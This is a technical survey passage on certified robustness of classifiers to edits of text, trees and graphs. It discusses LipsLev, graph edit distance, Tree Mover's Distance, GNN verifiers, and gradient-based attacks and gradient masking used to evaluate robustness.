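In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) aim to get a certificate from a single run of the network. Their method, LipsLev, multiplies one factor per layer, as the product bound does for vectors. Levenshtein distance only compares characters, but the layers after the first need a distance between sequences of vectors. For these, LipsLev uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the distance, and replacing one vector by another adds the norm of their difference. For example, the distance from (3, 1, 2) to (1, 2)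 is 3, by deleting the 3. For one-hot vectors and the ℓ∞ norm, every edit adds 1, so the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

The network has the following parts, and each contributes a factor:

- The embedding replaces each character by a trained vector. Its factor is the length of the longest of these vectors or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- The convolution slides a filter along the text. The filter has one matrix for each position it covers, and the factor is the sum of the norms of these matrices.
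- ReLU and the sum over all positions in the text have a factor of 1 each.
- The last layer multiplies the sum by a vector of weights for each class. For two classes, the factor is the norm of the difference between their weights (the dual norm, if the other layers don't use ℓ2).

With factors of 1.5, 1 and 2 for the embedding, convolution and last layer, the product is G = 3. A margin of 7 then gives a radius of 7/3, rounded down to 2 edits. (If the ratio is exactly a whole number, the last edit could still produce a tie.)

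The convolution factor is correct for replacements but too small for insertions and deletions. A replacement changes only one position in each placement of the filter, whereas an insertion also shifts the characters after it. Suppose a network turns a into 1 and b into 0, subtracts from each value the value six places later, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The embedding factor is 1 and the filter factor is 1 + 1 = 2, so the LipsLev bound implies that one edit changes the score by at most 2. In "abababababab", each letter equals the letter six places later, so only the last six letters contribute, and the score is 3. Inserting a b in the middle gives "abababbababab". The three a's before the insertion now each have a b six places later, so the score rises to 6, a change of 3 from one edit.

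The proof fails because it aligns the original and edited sequences separately for each position in the filter, but every position must use the same alignment. For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying the factor by the filter width gives a valid bound, because at most that many placements of the filter contain an inserted character. This divides the certificates by the filter width.

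### What LipsLev achieves

For training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's factor, so that the product is at most 1. They tested networks with one convolutional layer on AG-News, SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (film reviews) and Fake-News (news articles). Each row in the table below uses the norm that gave LipsLev its best result at distance 1. All figures are percentages of the test texts, and the Fake-News row is based on only 50 articles.

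| Data | Correct, no edits | Robust at distance 1 (exhaustive check) | Interval bounds, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 2 | Correct under attack, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

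Interval bound propagation tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. It fails when applied directly to text, because limits that cover any replacement at any position also cover every other text of the same length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore ran the first layers on each neighbour separately and computed limits only afterwards. This method certified more than LipsLev on IMDB, and also on SST-2 with the ℓ∞ norm (33.9% against 14.7%), but it took about as long as the exhaustive check. LipsLev was between about 900 and 140,000 times faster than the exhaustive check. For the network that reached 38.8% on AG-News, the speedup was about 3,000 times, less than the four orders of magnitude stated in the paper's abstract.

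Because of the error in the convolution factor, the LipsLev columns are proven only for replacements. At distance 1, the exhaustive check always found a higher share of robust texts than LipsLev certified, so the LipsLev totals at that distance may still be right for all edits, but an individual certificate could be wrong. The simple correction greatly reduces the share of texts that can be certified. For one version of the network, the share of 1,000 Fake-News articles that LipsLev certified fell from 88.9% at distance 1 to 4.3% at distance 10. That network's filter is 10 characters wide, so the corrected bound can guarantee only about 4.3% of the articles against a single insertion or deletion. A finer analysis might recover some of the loss.

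Making the network 1-Lipschitz also greatly reduces its accuracy. With ordinary training, the same type of network classified 86% to 89% of SST-2 sentences correctly, depending on the norm, but its Lipschitz constants were between 129 and 2,850 and it certified nothing. Penalizing the constant did not give a good compromise, because a weak penalty left almost nothing certified and a strong one produced networks that nearly always gave the same answer. A classifier that always picks the more common label would be right on 55.7% of SST-2 sentences, with a valid certificate at every distance. Its certified accuracy would be three times LipsLev's, so certified accuracy means little here without clean accuracy.

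Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG-News, certified texts averaged 259 characters and the others 228. This may be partly because the network adds up evidence from every position, so the margin can grow with length while the effect of one edit stays bounded. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character matters less to the meaning of a long text.

Adding convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy, so it's not clear that the method can scale. It also doesn't cover transformers, which usually receive tokens of several characters. One typing error can split a word into different tokens, and a bound would have to account for that. The slope of self-attention is unbounded in general, but a finite vocabulary limits the size of the token vectors, which makes this a smaller obstacle. However, the earlier bounds for such inputs grow with the text's length and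 use the ℓ2 norm, not edit distance.

Randomized smoothing works with any architecture. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies the majority vote over copies of a text with random deletions. *CERT-ED* (2024) reports a median radius of 3 edits at 91.7% accuracy on AG-News, although it appears to count edits in words instead of characters.

### Distances between trees

A computer program has a natural tree structure. In the expression x + 2·y, the root is a plus sign, and its children are x and a multiplication sign, which has the children 2 and y. **Tree edit distance** is the smallest number of node relabelings, insertions and deletions that turns one tree into another, or their smallest total weight if some edits count more than others. Deleting a node passes its children to its parent, and inserting one does the reverse.

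| Expression | Tree edits from x + 2·y | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| x − 2·y | 1 | relabel the root |
| x + 2 + y, as one sum of three terms | 1 | delete the multiplication sign |
| (x + 2)·y | 3 | relabel the root, delete the old multiplication sign, insert a plus sign above x and 2 |
| 2·y + x | 2 | delete x, insert it on the right |

The two expressions in the last row always have the same value. An *unordered* tree edit distance ignores the order of a node's children, so it puts these expressions at distance 0. But it also puts x − y and y − x at distance 0, which is wrong for most purposes.

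In 2007, Demaine and colleagues published an algorithm that computes the distance between two ordered trees of n nodes each in a number of steps proportional to n³. Ignoring constants, that is about a billion steps for trees of 1,000 nodes, compared with a million for strings of the same size. Zhang, Statman and Shasha proved in 1992 that computing the distance between unordered trees is NP-hard.

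Certificates are still possible despite this hardness because, as with strings, it is enough to bound the effect of a single edit, which does not require computing the distance between any two trees. The hardness matters when measuring the distance between two given programs, for example to find the closest failure in a collection.

### How a bound grows in a tree-structured network

A recursive network computes a vector for every node, from the leaves upwards, and classifies the tree by the vector at the root. Suppose it multiplies each child's vector by the same matrix of spectral norm c, adds the results to a vector for the node's own label, and applies an activation function that does not stretch distances. Luo and colleagues' rules for composed and added functions then lead to a bound.

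Relabeling a node k levels below the root changes that node's vector by at most some amount a, and each level above multiplies the change by at most c, so the root's vector changes by at most a·cᵏ. For k = 10, this bound is 1,024a if c = 2 but only about 0.001a if c = 0.5. A large c makes the certificate useless for deep trees, but if c is small, the leaves have almost no effect on the network's output.

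The number of children doesn't affect this bound, because only one path leads from a node to the root, but it does affect the bound for insertions and deletions. When a node with b children is deleted, its parent loses one vector and gains b. If no vector is longer than H, the root's vector changes by at most (b + 1)·H·cᵏ. With three children, H = 1 and c = 1, this bound is 4 at any depth.

The limit H also depends on how the tree branches. With c = 1 and ReLU, a vector can grow in proportion to the number of nodes below it, and a binary tree with ten full levels has 1,023 nodes. An activation function with bounded output avoids this growth. If the network uses a different matrix for each child position, inserting a node also changes which matrices apply to its later siblings, much like the shift that breaks the LipsLev bound.

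### Certified results for trees and code

Few certificates for trees seem to have been published. In the clearest example, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) certified a detector of malicious PDF files, using neither tree edit distance nor a recursive network. A PDF file contains a tree of objects, such as pages, metadata and scripts. Their distance counts how many of the subtrees directly under the root differ, whatever their size. Adding any number of pages therefore counts as a change of 1, even though it can switch on up to 1,195 of the detector's 3,514 binary input features, which would be a very large change under an ordinary norm.

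The detector is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and Chen and colleagues used interval analysis to bound its output over all the allowed changes. They verified an average of 92.27% of the malicious test files across three types of change. Accuracy on all test files was 99.74%, compared with 99.9% for ordinary training, but false alarms rose from 0.07% to 0.56% of harmless files. Training against insertions in 41 of the 42 possible subtrees raised false alarms to 2.3%. The guarantee covers only malicious files, which makes sense because an attacker has little reason to make a harmless file look dangerous.

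For program code, *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) describes adversarial training against sequences of changes that preserve what a program does. The training made networks more robust in tests but does not guarantee robustness to untested changes. For trees, too, attacks are easier to find than proofs of robustness. In *Adversarial Edit Attacks for Tree Data*, Paaßen (2019) fooled recursive networks and other tree classifiers using only the tree edit distance and a few queries, without access to gradients.

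### When one edit changes the right answer

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, argue that no distance between sentences can suit every task. "I am happy" and "I am sad" differ in one word and have the same grammatical structure, so a classifier of sentence structure should give them the same label, but a sentiment classifier should not. Sun and colleagues also call language "non-metrizable", which is too strong. Levenshtein distance is a metric on text, although no metric matches meaning for every purpose.

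Changing one character can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" are one edit apart, and a classifier that reports whether the bridge is safe should give them different labels. Suppose its score g is positive for the first sentence and negative for the second, and has Lipschitz constant L with respect to edit distance. The two scores differ by at most L and have opposite signs, so each is less than L away from zero, and the Lipschitz bound cannot certify either sentence against one edit. A correct classifier can still be 1-Lipschitz, but its robustness radius at both sentences must be zero.

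If a classifier has a valid certificate of one edit at either sentence, it gives both the same label and is wrong about one of them. At most one sentence in each such pair can therefore count as both correct and stable, so if 10% of a test set consists of these pairs, no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy at distance 1. Training for a higher figure would push the classifier towards ignoring the word "not".

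The usual reply is to choose a distance suited to the task by allowing only edits that should leave the answer unchanged. A 2019 study that Abad Rocamora and colleagues build on allowed a character to be replaced only by one on a neighbouring key of an English keyboard, which left at most 206 altered versions of an SST-2 sentence, compared with 33,742 for all single edits. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) let the user program the allowed changes and certify the robustness of LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one element at a time. For source code, the allowed changes can be renamings and other rewrites that preserve the program's behaviour.

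This works best when a rule can decide which changes are harmless. A compiler's rules can guarantee that a renaming preserves what a program does, but no comparable rules exist for sentiment. Even the keyboard rule can change a word's meaning, since r and t are neighbours and "fears" can become "feats". Each certificate also applies only to its own set of allowed edits, so a radius of 2 under one set does not imply a radius of 2 under another. Sun and colleagues avoid choosing an input distance by measuring distances between the network's hidden representations.

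## Inputs that are graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or scientific papers and the citations between them. The trees in the previous section are graphs too, but they have a root and no loops. In a general graph, no node comes first and a node's neighbours have no order, so it can be hard to tell whether two graphs are the same.

### How a graph neural network works

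Every node starts with a feature vector, which for an atom might encode the chemical element. A **graph neural network** updates the vectors of all the nodes at once, layer by layer. In the common message-passing design, which Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) describe in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, each layer replaces a node's vector h by

relu(W₁h + W₂a + b),

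where a is the sum, mean or maximum of the neighbours' vectors. All nodes share the weights W₁, W₂ and b. After k layers, a node's vector depends on every node up to k steps away. The network can classify a single node from that node's final vector. To classify the whole graph, it first pools the final vectors of all the nodes, for example by adding them up.

Suppose every node in the path 1–2–3–4 has the single feature 1, and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own. After one layer the values are 2, 3, 3 and 2, and after two they are 5, 8, 8 and 5. The graph's score is the sum of these final values, 26.

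### Changes to node features

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2021) separates changes to the node features from changes to the edges. If the edges stay fixed, the network is a function of one long vector of features, so the norms and Lipschitz bounds from earlier sections apply.

The edges enter this function through the **adjacency matrix** S, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. If x lists one feature per node, Sx lists the sum of that feature over each node's neighbours. A *graph filter* computes h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + …, with trained coefficients h₀, h₁, h₂, …. The filter multiplies the part of x that lies along an eigenvector of S by h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …, where λ is the eigenvalue. Its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest absolute value of h(λ) over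 the eigenvalues of S. For the path, the largest eigenvalue is 1.62. Each layer of the example computes x + Sx, so its constant is 2.62, and two layers have a constant of 6.85.

Arghal and colleagues state this result for every ℓp norm, but it holds in general only for ℓ2. In a star with nine leaves, raising every leaf's feature by 1 raises the centre's sum by 9, although the adjacency matrix's largest eigenvalue is 3.

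Small changes to features can matter in practice. Liu and colleagues checked a fraud detector for Amazon accounts, a network that averages over neighbours. Changing only the length of a username, between 1 and 10, could change the answer for 29.1% of the nodes. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) extends this kind of check to edge features, but it too leaves the set of edges unchanged.

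### The distance problem on a four-node path

Measuring robustness to edge changes requires a distance between graphs. The difference between their adjacency matrices is a poor one because it depends on how the nodes are numbered. If nodes 2 and 3 of the path 1–2–3–4 swap numbers, the graph is still the same path, but its edges are now 1–3, 3–2 and 2–4. Half of the 16 entries in the matrix change, and the difference between the two matrices has a spectral norm of 2.

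Adding one edge without renumbering the nodes changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, and the difference has a spectral norm of 1 wherever the edge goes. By this measure, adding an edge can be a smaller change than renumbering the nodes, which leaves the graph unchanged.

The spectral norm also does not depend on how much adding or deleting an edge changes the paths between nodes. In a path of 100 nodes, joining the two ends reduces the distance between them from 99 steps to 1, while joining nodes 1 and 3 shortens any route by at most one step. Both changes have norm 1, and so does deleting the middle edge, which splits the graph in two.

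A graph network's score depends on where an edge is added. In the four-node example, joining nodes 1 and 4 makes a ring and raises the score from 26 to 36. Joining nodes 1 and 3 instead makes a triangle with a tail and raises it to 38.

### Graph edit distance

**Graph edit distance** is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one graph into another, regardless of how the nodes are numbered. The edits are inserting or deleting an edge, inserting or deleting a node without edges, and changing a node's label. As with strings and trees, some edits can be given more weight than others. The renumbered path is at distance 0 from the original path, and the ring and the triangle with a tail are each at distance 1 from it.

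Graph edit distance is hard to compute because it requires finding the best way to match the nodes. Two graphs of 4 nodes have 24 possible matchings, and two graphs of 20 nodes have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The problem is NP-hard, which can be shown using another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph contains a path that visits every node exactly once. Turning a connected graph with n nodes and m edges into a plain path of n nodes takes at least m − n + 1 edits, because the path has only n − 1 edges and each edit removes at most one. That many edits are enough exactly when the graph already contains a path that visits every node once. A fast way to compute the distance would therefore also solve the path problem quickly.

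Even checking whether the distance between two graphs is zero is hard in general, because it means deciding whether they are the same up to the numbering of their nodes, and no polynomial-time algorithm for this is known. Chuang and Jegelka (2022) note in *Tree Mover's Distance* that no known metric both separates all different graphs and takes polynomial time to compute. Researchers have therefore proved stability bounds for other distances, which are easier to relate to what a graph network computes.

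### Comparing graph operators

In *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019) keep the spectral norm but first renumber one graph to make the difference between the matrices as small as possible. The renumbered path is then at distance 0 from the original. Computing this distance still requires a search over all matchings, but any one matching gives an upper bound that a proof can use.

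If this distance is ε, the output of a graph filter on an input of length 1 changes by at most

C(1 + δ√N)ε,

plus terms of order ε². Here N is the number of nodes, C is the Lipschitz constant of the frequency response h(λ), and δ, which is at most 8, describes how far the eigenvectors of the change are out of line with those of the graph. Training can control C, but δ depends on the change itself.

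The bound can be very loose. Gama and colleagues scale their filters so that |h(λ)| ≤ 1, so no change to the graph can move the output by more than 2. For a graph of 1,582 nodes and the largest possible δ, the bound with C = 1 is about 319ε, which is less than 2 only if ε is below 0.0063. But if S is the plain adjacency matrix of an unweighted graph, adding or deleting an edge gives an ε of at least 1. The theorem is more useful for small errors in edge weights, and Gama and colleagues have estimation errors in mind, not attacks.

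They also prove a version for relative changes, which are larger where the graph has stronger connections. If every edge weight grows by 1%, an eigenvalue of 1 moves to 1.01, but an eigenvalue of 100 moves to 101. A filter whose response varies quickly near 100 could then give a very different output, so stability requires the response to flatten out as λ grows. A filter that flattens out in this way cannot separate patterns that belong to different large eigenvalues. According to Gama and colleagues, the nonlinear activations compensate by spreading part of the signal to smaller eigenvalues, where the next layer can separate it stably.

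For a network of L layers with F features each, the bound is multiplied by a further LF^(L−1), which is 12,288 for three layers and 64 features. Gama and colleagues tested one layer on a graph of 1,582 films, predicting how users would rate *Star Wars*. A penalty on steep responses made the network's output more stable and left its error about the same (0.83 rating points versus 0.84). The measured changes were well below the theoretical bounds.

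Arghal and colleagues turn the conditions on the frequency response into training constraints. When the graph changes over time, they sample eigenvalues and enforce the limit only at the samples. With high probability over the sampling, the limit then holds for most eigenvalues from the same distribution, but an unusual graph may violate it. Their training step also treats a rotation as preserving a vector's largest entry, when it preserves only the length. A filter with K coefficients can therefore exceed the intended limit by a factor of up to √K, even at the sampled eigenvalues.

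More recent work changes the kind of perturbation or the kind of guarantee:

- *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the expected change for random features instead of the worst case.
- *ASEHybrid* (2026) divides the adjacency matrix by the nodes' degrees. If the degrees are all of similar size, K edge changes then move the matrix by at most a constant times K divided by the smallest degree, so one edge matters less in a dense graph.
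- *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) bounds the effect of changing features and edge weights together. For networks that average over neighbours, the set of edges has to stay fixed. This is because a node with one neighbour takes on that neighbour's feature however small the edge weight is, then drops to zero when the edge disappears.
- *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) carries the relative bound over to networks that generate data on a graph.

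### Comparing a bound with a trivial one

A stability bound is useful only if it is lower than the largest change that any graph could cause. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, make this comparison for graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which add up the neighbours' vectors and pass the result through a small ordinary network. Let δ now be the spectral norm of the change to the adjacency matrix, L the number of layers and d the largest number of neighbours of any node. In the standard case, their bound beats the trivial one exactly when

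δL < 2(1 + d).

In the four-node example, turning the path into a ring changes the list of final node values by 5.8 in the ℓ2 norm. The stability bound is 12 and the trivial bound is 36.

Gany and colleagues evaluated the ratio of the two bounds on Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers, and on MUTAG, a collection of small molecules. A ratio of 1 or more means the stability bound adds nothing.

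| Edges removed | Cora, 2 layers | Cora, 8 layers | MUTAG, 2 layers | MUTAG, 4 layers | MUTAG, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at random | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.27 |
| 10%, chosen by an attack | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 10%, from the densest parts | 0.054 | 0.218 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| 50%, on the most shortest paths | 0.076 | 0.306 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 2.44 |

The location of the removed edges matters as well as their number. On Cora, the attack caused the smallest change in spectral norm, although its purpose was to worsen the network's predictions. A small operator distance therefore does not show that a change is harmless.

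The ratios on Cora are low partly because the trivial bound is weak there. It allows every node to have 168 neighbours, because one paper does, while the average is about 4. A low ratio also does not mean the stability bound is close to the real change.

Gany and colleagues' bound for graph attention networks, which weight each neighbour by a trained score, is never better than the trivial bound. Their bound assumes that every node whose neighbourhood changes could shift all of its attention, even if the new neighbour receives almost none. They suggest a sharper analysis based on the attention that the added or removed neighbours receive.

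### Tree Mover's Distance

Chuang and Jegelka build a distance from the information that message passing uses. The **computation tree** of a node has the node as its root, its neighbours as children, their neighbours as grandchildren, and so on. The tree can return to a node it has already included, so the tree for node 1 of the path has node 2 as its only child and nodes 1 and 3 as grandchildren.

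The distance between two trees is the distance between the features at their roots plus a weighted distance between their sets of subtrees. To compute the second distance, the subtrees are paired so that the total distance between paired subtrees is as small as possible, with the same rule giving the distance for each pair. If one tree has more subtrees than the other, the extra ones are paired with a blank tree, a single node whose features are all zero. This pairing is a case of *optimal transport*, the problem of moving one collection of items onto another over the smallest total distance. **Tree Mover's Distance** applies the same pairing to the complete sets of computation trees of two graphs.

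For two layers of message passing, the weights are 2 just below the root and ½ one level further down. Comparing the path with the ring then gives the following costs:

- Each end node of the path has one neighbour too few. The missing subtree has a root and two leaves, so it costs 2 × (1 + ½ × 2) = 4.
- Each middle node has a neighbour that lacks one leaf, which costs 2 × ½ = 1.

The total is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The same calculation gives 12 for the triangle with a tail, so this distance distinguishes two changes that both count as 1 in edit distance and in spectral norm.

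Chuang and Jegelka prove that the score of a GIN changes by at most the Tree Mover's Distance times the product of the Lipschitz constants of its update functions. These constants are all 1 in the example, so the theorem limits the changes in score to 10 and 12. The score changes from 26 to 36 and from 26 to 38, reaching both limits. The bound will usually be looser for a trained network, which has negative weights and signals that partly cancel. The product of layer constants also grows with depth, as it does for ordinary networks.

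The weights come from Pascal's triangle. With four layers, the row is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and dividing each entry by the one before it gives the weights 4, 3/2, 2/3 and 1/4. They reflect the number of ways a signal can reach a node while staying in place at some layers.

The theorem also assumes that each update function maps zero to zero, which excludes most networks with biases. Without this condition, the bound can fail. An update that always outputs 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the bound would allow no change in the score, but if a second layer sums these outputs over each node's neighbours, the score depends on the number of edges.

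Computing the distance takes polynomial time. It requires solving a small transport problem for every pair of nodes at each level, then a final one over all the nodes. Chuang and Jegelka needed 0.34 seconds per pair of graphs averaging 30 nodes, and 32 seconds per pair averaging 284 nodes, or 24 with three parallel processes. At 32 seconds each, comparing all pairs in a collection of 1,000 such graphs would take about six months.

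Their experiments suggest that the distance reflects differences that matter to graph networks. A simple classifier that used only the distances reached 92.2% accuracy on MUTAG, compared with 89.4% for a GIN, though both figures varied by about 6 points between runs. On PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs, the GIN was slightly better, at 76.2% against 75.2%.

Chuang and Jegelka also trained GINs on one group of graphs and tested them on others. On data about chemicals that cause cancer in four groups of rodents, the distance between the training and test groups correlated at 0.71 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.49 for an earlier graph distance. When they split PROTEINS by size, the correlation was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 for networks trained on the smallest. These correlations come from few data points, since four rodent groups give only 12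 combinations of training and test data.

In a test with random changes to MUTAG graphs, the Lipschitz bound stayed above the observed changes in output and was reasonably tight. But Chuang and Jegelka estimated the Lipschitz constant from the largest ratio in a sample of graphs, so the result is evidence about typical changes, not a certificate.

### Different graphs at distance zero

Tree Mover's Distance can be zero for two different graphs, so it is a *pseudometric* rather than a metric. For example, if all nodes have the same features, the distance between a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles is zero at every depth, even though turning one graph into the other takes four edge changes. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, each of those has two neighbours, and so on, so all the computation trees are identical.

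A message-passing network cannot distinguish these graphs either, because it computes the same vector for every node in both. More generally, such networks can distinguish only graphs that the **Weisfeiler–Leman test** distinguishes. This test starts by giving nodes with equal features the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. Chuang and Jegelka prove that their distance is positive whenever the test distinguishes two graphs within the chosen depth.

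A distance of zero between these graphs is no problem for a stability bound, since the network gives both the same output, but it can be a problem for correctness. If the right answer depends on whether a molecule has one large ring or two small ones, the network gets one of the two graphs wrong even though the Lipschitz bound holds. Extra node features that describe a node's position in the graph can separate such pairs. So can counting the connected pieces, the simplest of the topological summaries covered in a later section. The operator distance of Gama and colleagues is zero only for renumbered copies, and it puts the ring and the triangles at distance 2.

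Two theoretical papers extend the Lipschitz approach to more networks. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves that message passing with means or normalized sums is Lipschitz under a pseudometric built up layer by layer. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves a similar result under a distance that also covers sparse graphs, where each node has few neighbours relative to the graph's size. Both prove that a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but certifying robustness would require its value.

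### Certificates for a fixed number of edge changes

Verification tools avoid the matching problem by starting from a known graph and keeping its node numbering. The distance is then the number of edges that differ. The user specifies which edges may change, how many may change in the whole graph, and sometimes how many may change at each node. For whole-graph classification, a certificate also covers every renumbered version of the allowed graphs, because renumbering the nodes does not change the network's output.

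Bojchevski and Günnemann published the first certificate for changes to a graph's structure in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019). Their training method increased the number of nodes they could certify and improved accuracy.

Checking every allowed graph is rarely practical. Cora has 7.3 million ordered pairs of nodes that could gain or lose an edge, so changing two of them gives about 27 trillion possible graphs. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete, even for a fixed network.

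GNNev, the tool of Liu and colleagues, gives each changeable edge a 0-or-1 variable and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. It first computes limits on the value at every node, using the attacker's budget to tighten them. For example, if a node has five neighbours with positive features and an attacker can delete only two edges, the sum cannot fall below that of the three smallest features. GNNev then encodes only the last layer and lets the earlier values vary freely within their limits. If no attack exists even with this freedom, the network is robust for that input. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again. Once it has encoded every layer, the answer is exact.

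RobLight, the tool of Lu and colleagues, replaces the solver with a fast test that returns "attack", "no attack" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", RobLight picks an undecided edge and repeats the test twice, once with the edge present and once with it absent. The work can double with each edge, but many branches end early. Liu and colleagues report that RobLight is faster than GNNev, although it handles only changes to edges.

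The following results are for GNNev on three-layer networks that sum over neighbours, with up to two deleted edges and 300 seconds per input.

| Data | What the network classifies | Nodes | Edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | single papers | 2,708 | 5,429 | solved every case within 40 s |
| CiteSeer | single papers | 3,312 | 4,715 | solved every case within 120 s |
| MUTAG | whole molecules | 17.9 on average | 39.6 on average | solved most cases within seconds |
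| ENZYMES | whole proteins | 32.6 on average | 124.3 on average | faster than an earlier exact tool on 54.8% of solvable cases |

The small protein graphs were the hardest. A three-layer network uses every node in the graph to classify a protein. To classify a paper, it uses only the nodes within three steps, which would be about 15 if each node had two incoming neighbours.

A solved case may still be non-robust. In most of the tests by Liu and colleagues, a small budget was enough for a successful attack, and networks that average over neighbours were the most fragile. In the username test described earlier, no method can certify more than 70.9% of the nodes. When the attacker could set one feature to any value within its allowed range, up to 75.8% of attacks on the Amazon and Yelp fraud detectors succeeded, leaving at most 24.2% to certify in the worst case.

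These exact methods remain limited to shallow networks and a moderate number of changeable edges. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) uses randomized smoothing, explained in the section on random perturbations, to certify robustness for any graph network.

The choice of which edges may be changed also affects what the results mean. On MUTAG, changing a single edge made an averaging network give a false positive in 12.7% of cases, but adding or deleting a bond often produces a molecule that cannot exist. A certificate against all such changes is stronger than a chemist needs. Even when the new molecule is possible, it may affect cells differently, in which case a different answer would be correct.

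## Measuring the distance to the nearest failure by attack and by proof

GNNev and RobLight search for an attack and for a proof that none exists in the same run. On larger networks, separate tools usually do the two searches. A failure found at distance u shows that the robustness radius is at most u, and a proof that no failure lies within distance l shows that it is at least l. For the toy network at (1, 2), the earlier search and certificate put the ℓ2 radius between 0.75 and 1.67.

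*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) computes both bounds and uses Lipschitz continuity to guarantee that they converge to the true radius. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier, which always finds a counterexample if one exists, can also find this radius by bisection. If the radius is known to be at most 2, ten runs of the verifier determine it to within 0.002, but even one run on a single image may take too long.

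### Searching with gradients

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a failure within a fixed radius of an input. It moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves it back to the nearest point within the radius if it has gone outside, and repeats. The share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

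This attack can miss a failure even in the toy network. The network answers B at about 6% of the points within distance 2 of (1, 2), but B's score is zero everywhere near (1, 2), so the gradient doesn't show how to raise it. The attack lowers A's score instead and ends at (−0.41, 0.59), where A's score is still higher by 0.17. Starting from random points helps, because about 28% of them have x₁ greater than x₂, and from there the gradient leads to a failure. At least one of ten random starts therefore finds a failure about 96% of the time.

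Minimal-perturbation attacks search for the nearest failure rather than searching within a fixed radius. DeepFool treats the scores as linear and steps straight to the estimated boundary. Starting from (2, 1), it reaches the toy network's boundary at (2.1, 0.7), which is 1.70 from (1, 2). The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the network still predicts the original class. From the same start, it can move along the boundary to the nearest failure, which is 1.58 from (1, 2).

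The measured distance also depends on the norm that the attack was designed for. Weng and colleagues attacked a seven-layer MNIST network with CW, run as an ℓ2 attack, and with I-FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack similar to PGD. CW found failures at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.50, compared with 4.44 for I-FGSM, so using I-FGSM alone would have overestimated the ℓ2 distance about threefold. In the ℓ∞ norm, I-FGSM found closer failures, at an average distance of 0.288 compared with 0.455 for CW.

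### When a weak attack makes a network look robust

**Gradient masking** means that a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though they exist. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can be enough to cause it. At (4, 1), the toy network answers B by a margin of 1, and PGD finds the failure 0.32 away. If we multiply both scores by 300, the margin becomes 300 and the slope of the logistic loss falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack does not move. The network now appears robust, although all its answers are the same.

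Defensive distillation, an early defence, had a similar effect because it trained networks to produce very large scores. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, 50 steps of I-FGSM did not fool the distilled networks on every image. With 250 steps on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST, the attack always succeeded. Attacking the scores directly, as CW does, avoids the vanishing loss.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide its gradients. It can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. It can add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run is unreliable for the next. Or it can make gradients vanish or explode, for example by running the input through a long optimization loop.

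To get around rounding, an attacker can use **backward pass differentiable approximation** (BPDA), which applies the real rounding step when computing the scores but treats it as leaving the input unchanged when computing the gradient. To get around randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many runs. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

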